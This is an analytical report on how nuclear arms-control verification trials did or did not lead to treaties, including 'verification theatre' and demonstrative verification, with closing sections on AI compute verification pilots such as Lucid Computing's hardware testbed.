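Inspectors can reveal a random sampling rate more safely than a tolerance, provided that the host records every request, because the host still can't know which requests they will choose. If the host knows that inspectors will rerun 1% of its recorded requests, it can calculate that 50 forbidden requests have about a 60% chance of going unchecked. With 500 forbidden requests, the chance that none is rerun falls below 1%.

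Researchers are working on ways to check AI systems without seeing their secrets. The research organisation FAR.AI reviews many of these methods in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The report covers a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that FAR.AI held in May with the Center for AI Safety. One proposal would let an auditor test a model without receiving it, while the developer never sees the test questions. This would protect both sides, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass the test.

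Confidential computing, which some current chips already support, is one way to do this. The chip runs the work in an encrypted area and provides a signed statement of which software and model it has loaded. However, both sides have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the encryption keys. That would be difficult between the United States and China if the chips and keys came from only one of them. Current versions also offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks, which matters because the host has the chips. These versions are generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

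Zero-knowledge proofs would rely less on the chip maker. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing its private inputs. Producing such a proof used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. Researchers at the workshop described rapid progress over the past two years and thought real-time proofs for the most advanced models were increasingly plausible in the coming years. Each proof covers only the calculation it describes, so it would not show what other chips were doing.

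Sensors that measure power use or other physical signals give a rougher picture, which *AViD Workshop 2026* treats as a possible advantage for international agreements because it may reveal fewer commercial secrets. External measurements may also be harder for a state to fake than statements from chips it controls. Two researchers at the workshop presented early research on using power readings to identify the general type of work a chip is doing without revealing more.

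The sensors raise the same problem of trust as the British and Norwegian box, since the host needs to know that they send out only what the two sides agreed to. Some workshop participants suggested publishing the designs so that both sides could examine them. An open design would help the two sides find hidden functions, but each side would still have to check that the installed sensor matched the design.

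Research on measuring leaks is also at an early stage. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information given away in six limited verification tasks, but he cautions that this work does not show whether a complete inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state. A pilot could test part of this by having analysts try to extract as many secrets as they can from the data it releases. Like the Livermore scientists, the analysts would need to start with the kind of knowledge a rival developer already has.

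## Why some demonstrations reached treaties and others did not

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and less than two years later their governments signed rules that used the same method. In the following decade, experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA designed a way to check weapons plutonium without revealing secret information about it, but no government ever used it. Lack of effort or expertise does not explain the difference, because the plutonium project lasted six years and produced a detailed design.

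Transfer is the adoption of a trial's methods in a binding agreement or in the inspections carried out under it. Comparing trials on five points helps show what makes transfer more likely: whether governments were negotiating a treaty at the time, whether the trial settled an issue that was holding the treaty up, who hosted the trial, what governments adopted, and how long adoption took.

### The Trilateral Initiative

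The plutonium project was the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Both countries had more weapons material than they needed, and they wanted to show that they would not reuse it. In 1993 the United States had placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring, but it could withdraw them at will. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the new system would have made monitoring permanent and extended it to objects with secret properties.

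The planners decided to accept secret forms of plutonium without establishing that these were warhead parts, which avoided the initialisation problem. Confirming that each object came from a particular model of warhead, or following warheads from the moment crews removed them from missiles, would have raised greater security problems.

Cliff and colleagues report that every measurement method they considered could reveal secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. They therefore planned to use an information barrier that would indicate whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a minimum agreed for each facility. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

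With a minimum of 2 kilograms, a container that originally held 4 kilograms of plutonium could have lost almost half of it and still passed. Inspectors would have had to rely on seals and cameras to detect the loss.

The planners also needed to know how many containers to check. They assumed that a state could change the strategic balance by taking back about 1% of the monitored stock, and they based their sample sizes on that figure, although they never formally adopted it. If a state had tampered with 1% of 10,000 containers, inspectors would need to measure about 294 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered container. With only 1,000 containers, they would still need to measure about 258. Both figures assume that the equipment detects every tampered container it measures.

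The legal work went well too. According to Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer who took part in the talks, the parties negotiated a model agreement between 1999 and 2001. Under it, a state could choose which material to submit but could not take it back for weapons. Shea writes that by November 2001 Russia and the United States were about to accept the text and had largely agreed how to begin at one storage site in each country.

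The initiative then lost political support. The Bush administration did not back the international disarmament programme that had endorsed it in 2000, and the Putin administration was less supportive than its predecessor. Cliff and colleagues add that Russia's representative on the IAEA board asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an actual agreement and did not get it. A separate deal signed in 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, had already drawn much political attention away from the initiative. That deal made no provision for monitoring plutonium in secret forms, so it did not need the new equipment.

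In September 2002 the two governments declared the work complete and announced further three-way talks, which never took place. Shea later wrote that the new administrations had decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

The joint working group reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from checking material released from weapons programmes. It said that its technologies would work on any form of plutonium, and that many of its approaches could apply more widely. The IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, went further, telling member states that the agency could use them to verify "any form of fissile material". That would include uranium, for which the project had never developed a method.

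Some practical problems also remained unsolved. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, each state would want to examine it by secret methods, which could take 18 months, and might then reject it without explanation. Alternatively, the states could build several copies and let the IAEA take one away to examine. Nobody had settled what would happen after a failed measurement, or how hard the material had to be to recover before monitoring could stop. The Americans wanted to submit whole pits (the plutonium cores of warheads), while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into 2-kilogram balls first.

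In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew (2021) thinks that with more time the parties could probably have resolved their differences over authentication, cost and permanence. This is plausible for cost, which one unofficial estimate put at only $10 million a year. It is less certain for authentication, which even Britain and the United States argued over in 2011.

### Two boxes that worked

While the initiative was still running, the United States showed Russian officials a similar device at Los Alamos. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that on 16 August 2000 the device confirmed that a real pit had the declared characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium, without revealing secret information. Few trials for a foreign audience have used a real weapon component.

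The device checked six properties, including the mass, age and symmetry of the plutonium. The American team first measured two unclassified samples and showed the visitors the full data. They then switched the device to secure mode and measured the pit. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the earlier samples, and the team measured it again in secure mode to show that the lights matched the known results. This check was sensible because a device rigged to pass everything might have given the wrong lights on a known sample, but it would not have exposed a device that could recognise the pit and treat it differently.

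The laboratory pursued the idea further in *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, June 2001), which set out a simpler version for a storage site in Russia. But the demonstration did not lead to a binding agreement.

Work on the Trilateral Initiative's device, known as the AVNG, continued for years after the initiative ended. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a joint paper by American, Russian and IAEA specialists, had set out the requirements. The United States paid for the device, and a Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov built it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019).

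The laboratory demonstrated the AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area, where they followed the measurements by telephone each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how the observers made sure that the video was genuine. They gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording. They also asked the operators to wave at the camera at a particular moment, and once chose the next plutonium sample.

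The device showed the right combination of lights for every sample, but the samples were easy to classify. It tested whether a container held more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The plutonium samples that Kondratov and colleagues describe measuring weighed 1 or 3.5 kilograms and had ratios of 0.07 or 0.25. The laboratory had also made a 2-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but their account reports no measurement of it.

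The organisers included one fake. It contained californium, which gives off neutrons, and europium, whose gamma rays do not match those of plutonium. A harder test might have combined californium with a little weapons-grade plutonium, so that the gamma rays looked right and the extra neutrons made the plutonium's mass seem larger.

The team also opened a door during a secret measurement, cut the power and staged three other faults, and the AVNG responded correctly each time. These tests were mostly about protecting Russian secrets, and none tested whether the Americans would notice if someone had altered the device to show green lights. The demonstration also completed the laboratories' contract, which gave both sides a practical reason to want a good result.

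The AVNG worked as its designers intended under favourable conditions. Mayhew points out that the IAEA would still have to authenticate it before using it. But the lack of an agreement to use it is not evidence of whether it would pass authentication.

### Measuring nuclear explosions

The 1988 measurements, called the Joint Verification Experiment, concerned an existing treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

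The dispute was partly about geology. Seismologists can estimate the size of an explosion from the waves it sends through the ground. But the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries these waves better than the rock under Nevada, so a formula based on American tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. The administration wanted its inspectors to measure Soviet tests at the test site instead.

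It favoured a method that uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the speed indicates its size.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan. Each government also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests, which helped seismologists allow for the geological differences between the sites. Diplomats were already negotiating new verification rules for the treaty. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that let inspectors use the cable method at tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. It also provided for seismic stations in the host country and for on-site inspections of somewhat smaller tests.

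The experiment met the American objection directly by showing that a foreign team could bring its own equipment to a secret site and take a useful measurement. It also gave both countries experience as host and inspector. It did not test whether inspectors could detect cheating, since neither host tried to disguise the size of its explosion. Many seismologists thought distant measurements were already accurate enough. If they were right, the experiment may have mattered more for overcoming political resistance than for solving a technical problem.

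The protocol produced little evidence about Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, about seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

Preparing to monitor a complete test ban took much longer. The Group of Scientific Experts, whose work Bonin and colleagues call "foundational" for today's monitoring network, formed in 1976. Over the next two decades it held three large technical tests, in which observatories in dozens of countries shared their seismic data:

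- In 1984, they exchanged mainly summary measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal.
- In 1991, they exchanged much more of the original recordings.
- From 1995, a prototype data centre near Washington collected data continuously from the main stations.

By the time of the third test, governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. For much of the group's existence, though, nobody was negotiating a complete ban. The group had an official mandate from the disarmament conference in Geneva, so it could continue its work when the prospects for a ban were poor.

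These tests also had an advantage over most trials because much of their data came from earthquakes. Nobody chose when or where the earthquakes would happen, and they came in all sizes, so participants could find out which ones the network missed by comparing its results with those of other observatories. However, earthquakes involve no attempt at concealment, so the tests could not establish how often the network would detect a small nuclear explosion that a state had tried to muffle by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

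The network has since detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. These were real explosions that no trial organiser had arranged, so they are better evidence than the group's own exercises. But North Korea wanted the world to know about them, so detecting them is only weak evidence that the network would detect tests a state tried to hide.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

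Governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention could arrange routine inspections of declared chemical facilities, but they also needed a way to investigate places that a state had not declared. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice. The proposal alarmed defence officials in several countries, eventually including the United States, because an accusation about chemical weapons could force them to open an unrelated secret site, such as a nuclear weapons store.

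From the late 1980s Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites to find out how much they threatened secrets unrelated to the treaty. British officials played both inspectors and hosts. The hosts put away papers, covered sensitive equipment and sometimes let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Britain reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva and argued that hosts could protect unrelated secrets without making the inspection useless. Other governments also held practice inspections.

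The Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, lets hosts use all these methods under the name "managed access". A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. The practice inspections clearly influenced these rules, but so did bargaining between governments. In 1991 the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, and that concession may have done as much to make agreement possible as the practice inspections did.

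The transfer was partial, because governments adopted the rules but did not use them. In the Convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. Governments accused Syria and Russia of breaking the Convention during that time but pursued the accusations in other ways.

A practice inspection cannot show whether a government would be willing to make a formal accusation or whether an accused state would let the inspectors in. The rules give a host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of this time, but nobody knows how much a determined host could hide or destroy. It is also unclear whether other governments would believe a clean report if the host had covered much of the equipment.

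The lack of inspection requests may mean that the threat of an inspection deterred states from cheating, or that governments avoided requests because they feared retaliation, embarrassment or having to reveal their intelligence sources. If governments are unwilling to request inspections, good rules for carrying them out add little assurance.

### Immature technology or a lack of demand

The table compares the six trials.

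| Trial | Were treaty talks under way? | Did it address an obstacle to agreement? | Host | What governments adopted | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes | Yes: measuring explosions on site | Both countries | Measurement method and inspection rules | 21 months |
| Group of Scientific Experts' tests | For part of the period | Yes: monitoring explosions worldwide | Many countries | Design of the seismic network | 20 years |
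| Practice challenge inspections | Yes | Yes: protecting unrelated secrets | Britain and others, at their own sites | Managed access rules | About four years |
| Trilateral Initiative | Only on a model agreement | Partly: checking plutonium in secret forms | United States and Russia, with the IAEA | Nothing binding | None |
| Los Alamos demonstration | Not on a treaty that needed it | No | United States | Nothing binding | None |
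| AVNG demonstration | Yes, on another subject | No | Russia | Nothing binding | None |

The technology in the last three cases was not fully ready, since nobody had solved the problem of authentication. This may help explain why those cases did not reach treaties, but governments do not always wait for technology to be ready before signing one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. When negotiations began, American agencies had sponsored little outside research on on-site monitoring of missile factories because they did not expect the Soviet Union to accept it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress. In late 1986 the US government gave Sandia National Laboratories three months to build a full-scale demonstration of equipment for monitoring a missile factory's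 perimeter and gates. The two countries signed the treaty in December 1987.

Inspectors also needed a radiation detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which had one. The United States finished developing it only after signing the treaty. The treaty led to joint reference measurements on the two missiles, which Bukharin and Doyle (2002) date to the summer of 1989 in *Transparency and Predictability Measures for U.S. and Russian Strategic Arms Reductions*.

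The INF case shows that governments can manage without a mature verification system for some tasks, but not that they could do so for warheads. Counting missiles is much easier than identifying a secret object in a sealed container, and Sandia could draw on earlier research and existing technology. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that more research beforehand might have helped the negotiators, who sometimes received proposals that were unusable or needlessly expensive.

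The other explanation is that governments had no use for the methods. In May 2002, while the Trilateral Initiative was coming to an end, Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which required large cuts in deployed warheads. The treaty contained no verification provisions, although American and Russian scientists had already demonstrated several measurement systems to each other. The two governments could still inspect each other's forces under START I, but they chose not to add further verification measures. Bukharin and Doyle suggested building on the demonstrations with new joint experiments, beginning in 2003.

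The AVNG is a more revealing case because treaty talks were under way when it was demonstrated. Presidents Obama and Medvedev had agreed two months earlier to negotiate the treaty that became New START. Woolf explains that the negotiators based its verification measures on experience with START, and that both teams included former START inspectors. They completed the talks in less than a year.

New START limited deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them, while the AVNG checked plutonium in storage containers. Even a perfect AVNG would not have helped negotiators resolve their main questions. For a method on trial to reach a treaty, governments therefore had to want an agreement that required that method, not just be interested in arms control.

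This version of the explanation fits the cases well, but it risks being circular, because anyone can say that governments must not have wanted a method they did not adopt. Evidence of whether governments wanted a method therefore has to predate the outcome. The Joint Verification Experiment meets this condition, because the American government had been asking for on-site measurements for years. The Trilateral Initiative also meets it, because Moscow refused to let its representative negotiate. The evidence is weaker for the Los Alamos demonstration.

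Technical progress and political demand also affect each other. Shea blames technical differences between Russia and the United States for part of the initiative's slow progress. If the experts had finished by 2000, they could have offered the system to two governments that still supported it, which might have produced an agreement before the politics changed. Politics alone therefore does not explain why the project ended.

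Mayhew describes a wider version of this problem, in which governments do not pay for technical work without the prospect of an agreement, and then have nothing ready when an agreement becomes possible. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided this because it kept working for years when a complete test ban looked unlikely. The specialists who built the AVNG also continued without an agreement in sight, but the opportunity they were preparing for has not come. As of April 2026, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired, and the VCDNP saw nothing to replace it.

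The hosting arrangements seem to have mattered less. Britain tested managed access on its own sites with its own officials and still influenced an international treaty, while the Trilateral Initiative involved all three parties that would have used its system but did not lead to a treaty. Joint hosting may help when each side doubts the other's willingness to admit inspectors, as in 1988, but six cases are too few to separate its effect from the other differences between them.

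The six trials are also too few to show how often trials succeed. Three led to adoption, but even if the six were a random sample of all trials ever held, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. They are instead well-known cases, chosen because they help explain why methods do or do not reach treaties, and they include no trials that ended without a published report.

The count also depends on which trials are counted separately. The AVNG grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, and the Los Alamos demonstration tested a closely related device. If these three count as one case, the result is three out of four. If they are counted separately and the list also includes Field Test 34, the Black Sea experiment, the UK–Norway exercises and LETTERPRESS (a 2017 exercise by Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden), the result is three out of ten.

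## When a trial stands in for a commitment

A trial that never leads to a treaty may still have taught its participants something useful, but it may also have helped a government look committed to an agreement it did not intend to make. Verification theatre is verification activity that mainly produces the appearance of assurance or commitment.

One way to identify a trial's main product is to ask what it would have left behind if nobody outside had heard about it. If it would still have left a measured error rate, a procedure that someone will use, or inspectors who can do a new job, the trial was not theatre, however much publicity it got. This test does not depend on the organisers' motives, which outsiders can rarely check.

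In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain, the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of its actual work. He also argued that the ritual of checking can reassure people even if it reveals little. A trial in which every seal has a signed form can reassure a government in the same way.

### Signs of theatre

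Outsiders can look for four signs:

- No existing or proposed rule would use the result.
- The organisers named no outcome that would count as failure.
- They announced a success without publishing a detailed report.
- The publicity was large and the resources were small.

A sign that a trial is standing in for a commitment is useful only if it is more common in such trials than in serious ones. The lack of a rule to verify is weak evidence, since the Group of Scientific Experts did valuable work for years while nobody was negotiating a complete test ban. A missing report is also weak evidence, because the host may be protecting secrets. If no outcome would count as failure, that is stronger evidence, because organisers can easily define failure in advance.

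A trial can stand in for a commitment even when the participants act in good faith. In June 2017, members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the US State Department and NTI had launched, spent a day talking through the dismantlement of a warhead. *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn 2017) reports that they assumed the equipment was authenticated and the inspected state would comply "fully and cooperatively". They concluded that tough challenges remained, but that existing methods offered a path that should make monitored dismantlement possible.

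The exercise was meant to combine the ideas of three working groups. Dunn's summary lists unsolved problems, including information barriers that were not yet workable systems. But the exercise's assumptions ruled out cheating. Seven years later, the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024) listed the partnership's conclusion under a heading that omitted the caution and stated that multilateral verification "is possible".

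### The "disarmament laboratory"

In June 2007 Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted the country to be a "disarmament laboratory". In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant (2019) asks whether Britain became one or was only a laboratory for disarmament diplomacy. Plant directed nuclear policy research at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

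Beckett spoke three months after Parliament voted to keep Britain's nuclear weapons, with over a quarter of Labour MPs voting against their government. Verification research let Labour's leaders show these sceptics that they were working towards the "mutual, balanced and verifiable" reductions the party had promised in 1997. Plant considers this a significant part of the motive for the research, but not all of it. The responsible ministers were not hardliners, and the evidence suggests they found the decision difficult.

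By 2019 Britain had reduced its arsenal to one type of nuclear weapon and was planning to cut its stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s. But no outsider verified these reductions, and no agreement prevented Britain from reversing them. In March 2021 the government raised its ceiling to 260 warheads and stopped publishing the number available for use.

Plant estimates that the verification research programme cost £2–3 million a year. By the figures he cites, that was roughly 0.05% to 0.075% of government spending on nuclear weapons, since the government had budgeted over £40 billion for the nuclear programme over ten years, or about £4 billion a year. Plant puts the share at less than 0.01%, apparently because he compared one year of research with ten years of weapons spending.

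The correct share is ten times larger but still tiny. It is also a poor measure of seriousness, because research costs far less than building submarines. Two of Plant's other observations are more revealing. The United States gave university groups about $5 million a year for verification research, more than Britain spent on its whole programme. Britain funded no technical research outside government except through subcontracts from its weapons laboratory. It also seems to have left out the military unit that carries out its existing arms control commitments, even though that unit's staff would be obvious candidates to host or conduct inspections.

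The publicity was also out of proportion to the work. Between 2007 and 2010, the project with Norway produced two exercises and a very simple information barrier. Rønbeck (2012) reported in *Norway's Approach to NATO's Deterrence and Defence Posture Review* that the project had attracted great international interest. In the same years, British and American specialists measured classified American objects and practised inspections at working weapons plants in both countries. Their collaboration had begun in 2000, but neither government acknowledged it until Barack Obama's second term. Hauck and Russell published their review of the 2011 dismantlement exercise five years later.

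This contrast is partly evidence against the charge that the trials were theatre. A government that wanted only applause would have had little reason to do most of its work in secret. But the secrecy had other explanations, including the George W. Bush administration's doubts about verification that depended on other countries' cooperation. The secret work also gave the United States a rare chance to measure Chevaline, a British warhead that was not in its own arsenal, so it did not necessarily serve disarmament.

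Plant thinks Britain knew more than it had in 1998 and deserved praise for working with states without nuclear weapons. But he also thinks it still lacked a practical capability, because it had invested little over two decades and for most of that time had aimed the programme more at diplomacy than at serious technical progress. His evidence fits an underfunded programme with a diplomatic purpose better than it fits a sham.

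### Exercise LETTERPRESS

The most ambitious British exercise of this period, LETTERPRESS, took place over two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, in buildings once used for nuclear weapons. Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden, known as the Quad, had spent two years preparing it. Participants used casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British nuclear bomb, and followed realistic handling procedures.

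Earlier exercises had mostly dealt with dismantling a warhead, which governments might agree to verify only at a late stage of disarmament. LETTERPRESS covered the period between removing warheads from deployment and delivering them for dismantlement, so it was closer to what a successor to existing treaties might require. According to the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), inspectors also compared these warheads with others that would stay in service and checked whether the host had declared everything on the site.

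Checking completeness means looking for undeclared weapons, but the Quad mentioned no hidden weapon for the inspectors to find. The three objectives it listed were to give players experience, identify where new technology or changes in host procedures might help, and gain experience developing verification procedures. The organisers could have achieved all three even if the inspectors had missed a warhead.

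A senior Swedish participant told Plant that those two weeks had been the most instructive of their life, but outsiders learned much less. In April 2018 the Quad said it was working on an evaluation report. In October 2019 Plant wrote that the Quad had given only general briefings and had not published a detailed report of the kind Britain and Norway had published on their exercises.

Plant's criticism needs qualifying, because an article on the exercise had appeared four months earlier. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) describes the inspectors' objectives, the technologies and some lessons. It also refers to a "successful monitoring result" and the "in-play success" of the multinational inspectorate. Success in the role-play is a real achievement for four countries working together, but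 it does not establish a detection rate.

The Quad's promises also became more modest. In 2016 Britain said the partnership would provide a "model verification protocol", which would set out inspection rules that negotiators could adapt. By 2018 the Quad was promising "model verification strategies" instead. Plant suspects Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the vaguer commitment, although he admits strategies may be more realistic.

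One change of wording proves little, but the plans for further exercises changed in a similar way. In 2016 Britain described a repeatable simulation, and ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) described LETTERPRESS as one of many planned exercises. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(11) Nuclear Disarmament Verifications* (2023) records that by November 2021 the partners were promising two programmes of study until 2022, followed by a joint product "possibly including an exercise". Cost may explain much of this, and Plant had already predicted that the budget would not allow a repeat. The partners did promise the joint product within the Non-Proliferation Treaty's next review cycle, which at least gives outsiders a deadline to hold them to.

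### What trials achieve between treaties

The best defence of these exercises, regardless of how well they measured detection, is that in most years governments would otherwise have done nothing, rather than agreed a treaty. Experienced inspectors retire, and much of what they know about classified sites is not in any public document. New START's negotiators could still call on former START inspectors, but when governments have no treaty to implement, exercises are one of the few ways to train successors.

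The European Leadership Network makes this case for the International Partnership, which by 2024 had brought together 30 countries and the European Union. The Network argues that continuous dialogue matters more as relations between states deteriorate, and that exercises help develop the next generation of experts. Bufford (2024) explains that the partnership began because states had no agreed concepts, tools and approaches for verifying the disarmament agreements they were likely to negotiate.

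The UK–Norway work also changed what governments considered normal. When it began, both countries faced scrutiny over whether Britain might pass on weapons information in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither knew how the other worked. Plant writes that the collaboration mattered more at first than technical progress. He argues that such cooperation now seems unremarkable because the project succeeded. Norwegian participants told him that the 2010 exercise had convinced them Britain's security concerns were genuine. LETTERPRESS was the first verification research the United States had done with states without nuclear weapons.

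The UK–Norway work was not theatre by the definition used here, because these results would matter even if nobody had publicised the exercises. The two countries also published the full design and software of their information barrier, which others could use.

Claims about training and relationships also need evidence. Organisers could report how many participants still work on verification and whether any have carried out real inspections. The British military's arms control unit apparently did not take part in the exercises, which weakens the claim that they prepared people for real inspections. The relationships were also mostly between friendly states. China and Russia observed the International Partnership's first phase, from 2015 to 2017, but did not join the second.

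### Sincere work as cover

Even a useful trial, run by sincere people, can help a government avoid a commitment. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In a 2010 paper, the UK-Norway Initiative called effective verification "an important precondition" for achieving the article's goals. The joint British and American report published by the National Nuclear Security Administration presents further research as a way to support future initiatives and meet the two countries' obligations under Article VI.

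Both claims are reasonable, but together they let a government count research as progress on disarmament and cite unfinished research as a reason to wait. This can happen without the scientists intending or even noticing it. Plant warns that the Nordic countries would not want to serve as "diplomatic cover" for nuclear-armed states that do not share their goals.

To show that a trial stood in for a commitment, a critic would need evidence that the trial reduced pressure on the government and that the government would otherwise have done more. The British evidence is weak. The government won the 2007 vote by 248 votes with Conservative support, so verification research probably did not decide the outcome, although it may have made the Labour rebellion smaller.

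RUSI's *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* (2020) reports a survey of European specialists on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They generally welcomed Britain's verification work, but those with more than six years in the field were less likely to view it positively. A substantial share did not understand how the Quad supported British disarmament policy. Respondents also considered political obstacles to disarmament more pressing than technical ones, and the results suggested that they would value the research less if no practical disarmament followed. If the research was cover, it was less effective with experienced observers. These findings are tentative, come from Plant's own institute, and measure opinions of Britain rather than pressure on its government.

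A government can show that it is serious by taking burdensome steps that make sense mainly if it expects inspectors to come. Plant recommends that Britain design its new weapons facilities with inspections in mind and explain what conditions would make it more likely to join an arms control agreement. In 2009 the British government promised only to consider how a new assembly plant might help with future verification.

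### Demonstrating compliance without a treaty

A state could also adopt real limits on its own and let outsiders check that it keeps to them. Patton and Podvig call this "demonstrative verification" in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The state makes a specific commitment, publishes a procedure for proving compliance, and relies on monitoring tools that anyone can use, such as commercial satellites.

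Their most detailed example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It would work as follows:

1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos, adding a long random number to each entry.
3. It publishes a hash of each entry. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. Anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches the code, but cannot work out the text from the code alone.
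4. Every six months, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. The state reveals them, and a further random choice picks one of the two silos.
5. The next day, the state opens that silo for satellites to photograph, or broadcasts the opening live beside a marker that satellites can later identify.

Unlike LETTERPRESS, this procedure supports a stated limit and can fail publicly on a date fixed in advance. Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in its silos and lists 50 of the loaded silos as empty. Each demonstration then has a 25% chance of selecting one of those 50, and the chance of at least one such selection over two years is about 68%. The state could refuse to open the silo, but the refusal would be public.

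Patton and Podvig acknowledge that each demonstration shows compliance only at that moment. They argue that a state could avoid exposure by emptying the 50 extra silos before each demonstration and refilling them afterwards, but that others would probably notice the 100 operations this would take every six months.

A dishonest state could cheat more easily by listing its 150 empty silos and entering 50 of them twice, with different random numbers. Every silo it might have to open would then be empty. The two entries selected in step 4 are meant to guard against this, but the chance that they name the same silo is only about 0.25%. If the state made a new list each time, as the procedure allows, the chance of catching it in ten years would be about 5%. Patton and Podvig concede that the chance of finding duplicates is "rather small", but this weakness defeats the scheme. A zero-knowledge proof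 could in principle fix it by showing that all 200 entries name different silos without revealing which ones.

A day's notice might also give the state enough time to remove a missile. They write that choosing the silo a day ahead guarantees that the state cannot do this, but by their own estimates, removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more.

Other demonstrations would prove even less. For satellites that might be weapons, Patton and Podvig suggest that a state publish a description or pictures. They admit that nobody could verify the description, but consider the state's willingness to provide one fairly strong evidence that the satellite is harmless. They overestimate this evidence, because a state hiding a weapon could publish a false description just as easily.

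Britain could use the more modest parts of the approach now. Patton and Podvig suggest that Britain and France publish reports on their forces using New START's definitions, which would make the two countries' claims more precise and easier to challenge. Demonstrations would probably be more complicated with missiles on submarines than with missiles in silos.

The report also outlines experiments, including one to test a method for showing that nuclear weapons have stayed in storage. A state would place barriers with metal reflectors outside its storage bunkers, and radar satellites would check that nobody had moved the barriers. To test this, researchers would set out objects in an open space, take a satellite image, then move some of the objects and put them back. Analysts would look for signs of the movement in a second image, and the researchers would reject any barrier design that failed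 to reveal it.

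## What current AI verification pilots test and leave out

The start-up Lucid Computing is setting up an AI verification pilot in which, as in Field Test 34, outsiders will try to defeat the equipment. Amodo is building a pilot of a different method, recomputation, and has asked the British government to consider attacking it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Each of these projects tests something that an international agreement might need, but none checks compliance with such an agreement.

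### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* is the company's own account, written as the project was starting, so it sets out plans and reports no test results. A government-funded research institute, which Lucid does not name, has agreed to let the company install equipment on two working servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Lucid plans to test three kinds of claim within 18 months.

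| Claim | Main evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A board that establishes each server's identity, which auditors can match to a physical location | Detect an unauthorised move |
| How the host uses them | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Estimate computation from power use to within 10%; detect traffic above an approved limit |
| Which model they run | Signed statements from the processors | None specific to this claim |

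The board starts up before the rest of the server and checks that the built-in software is genuine. It also signs the power readings so that any later change can be detected. The processors use confidential computing to identify the loaded model. Other devices limit the network traffic and measure it without keeping its contents.

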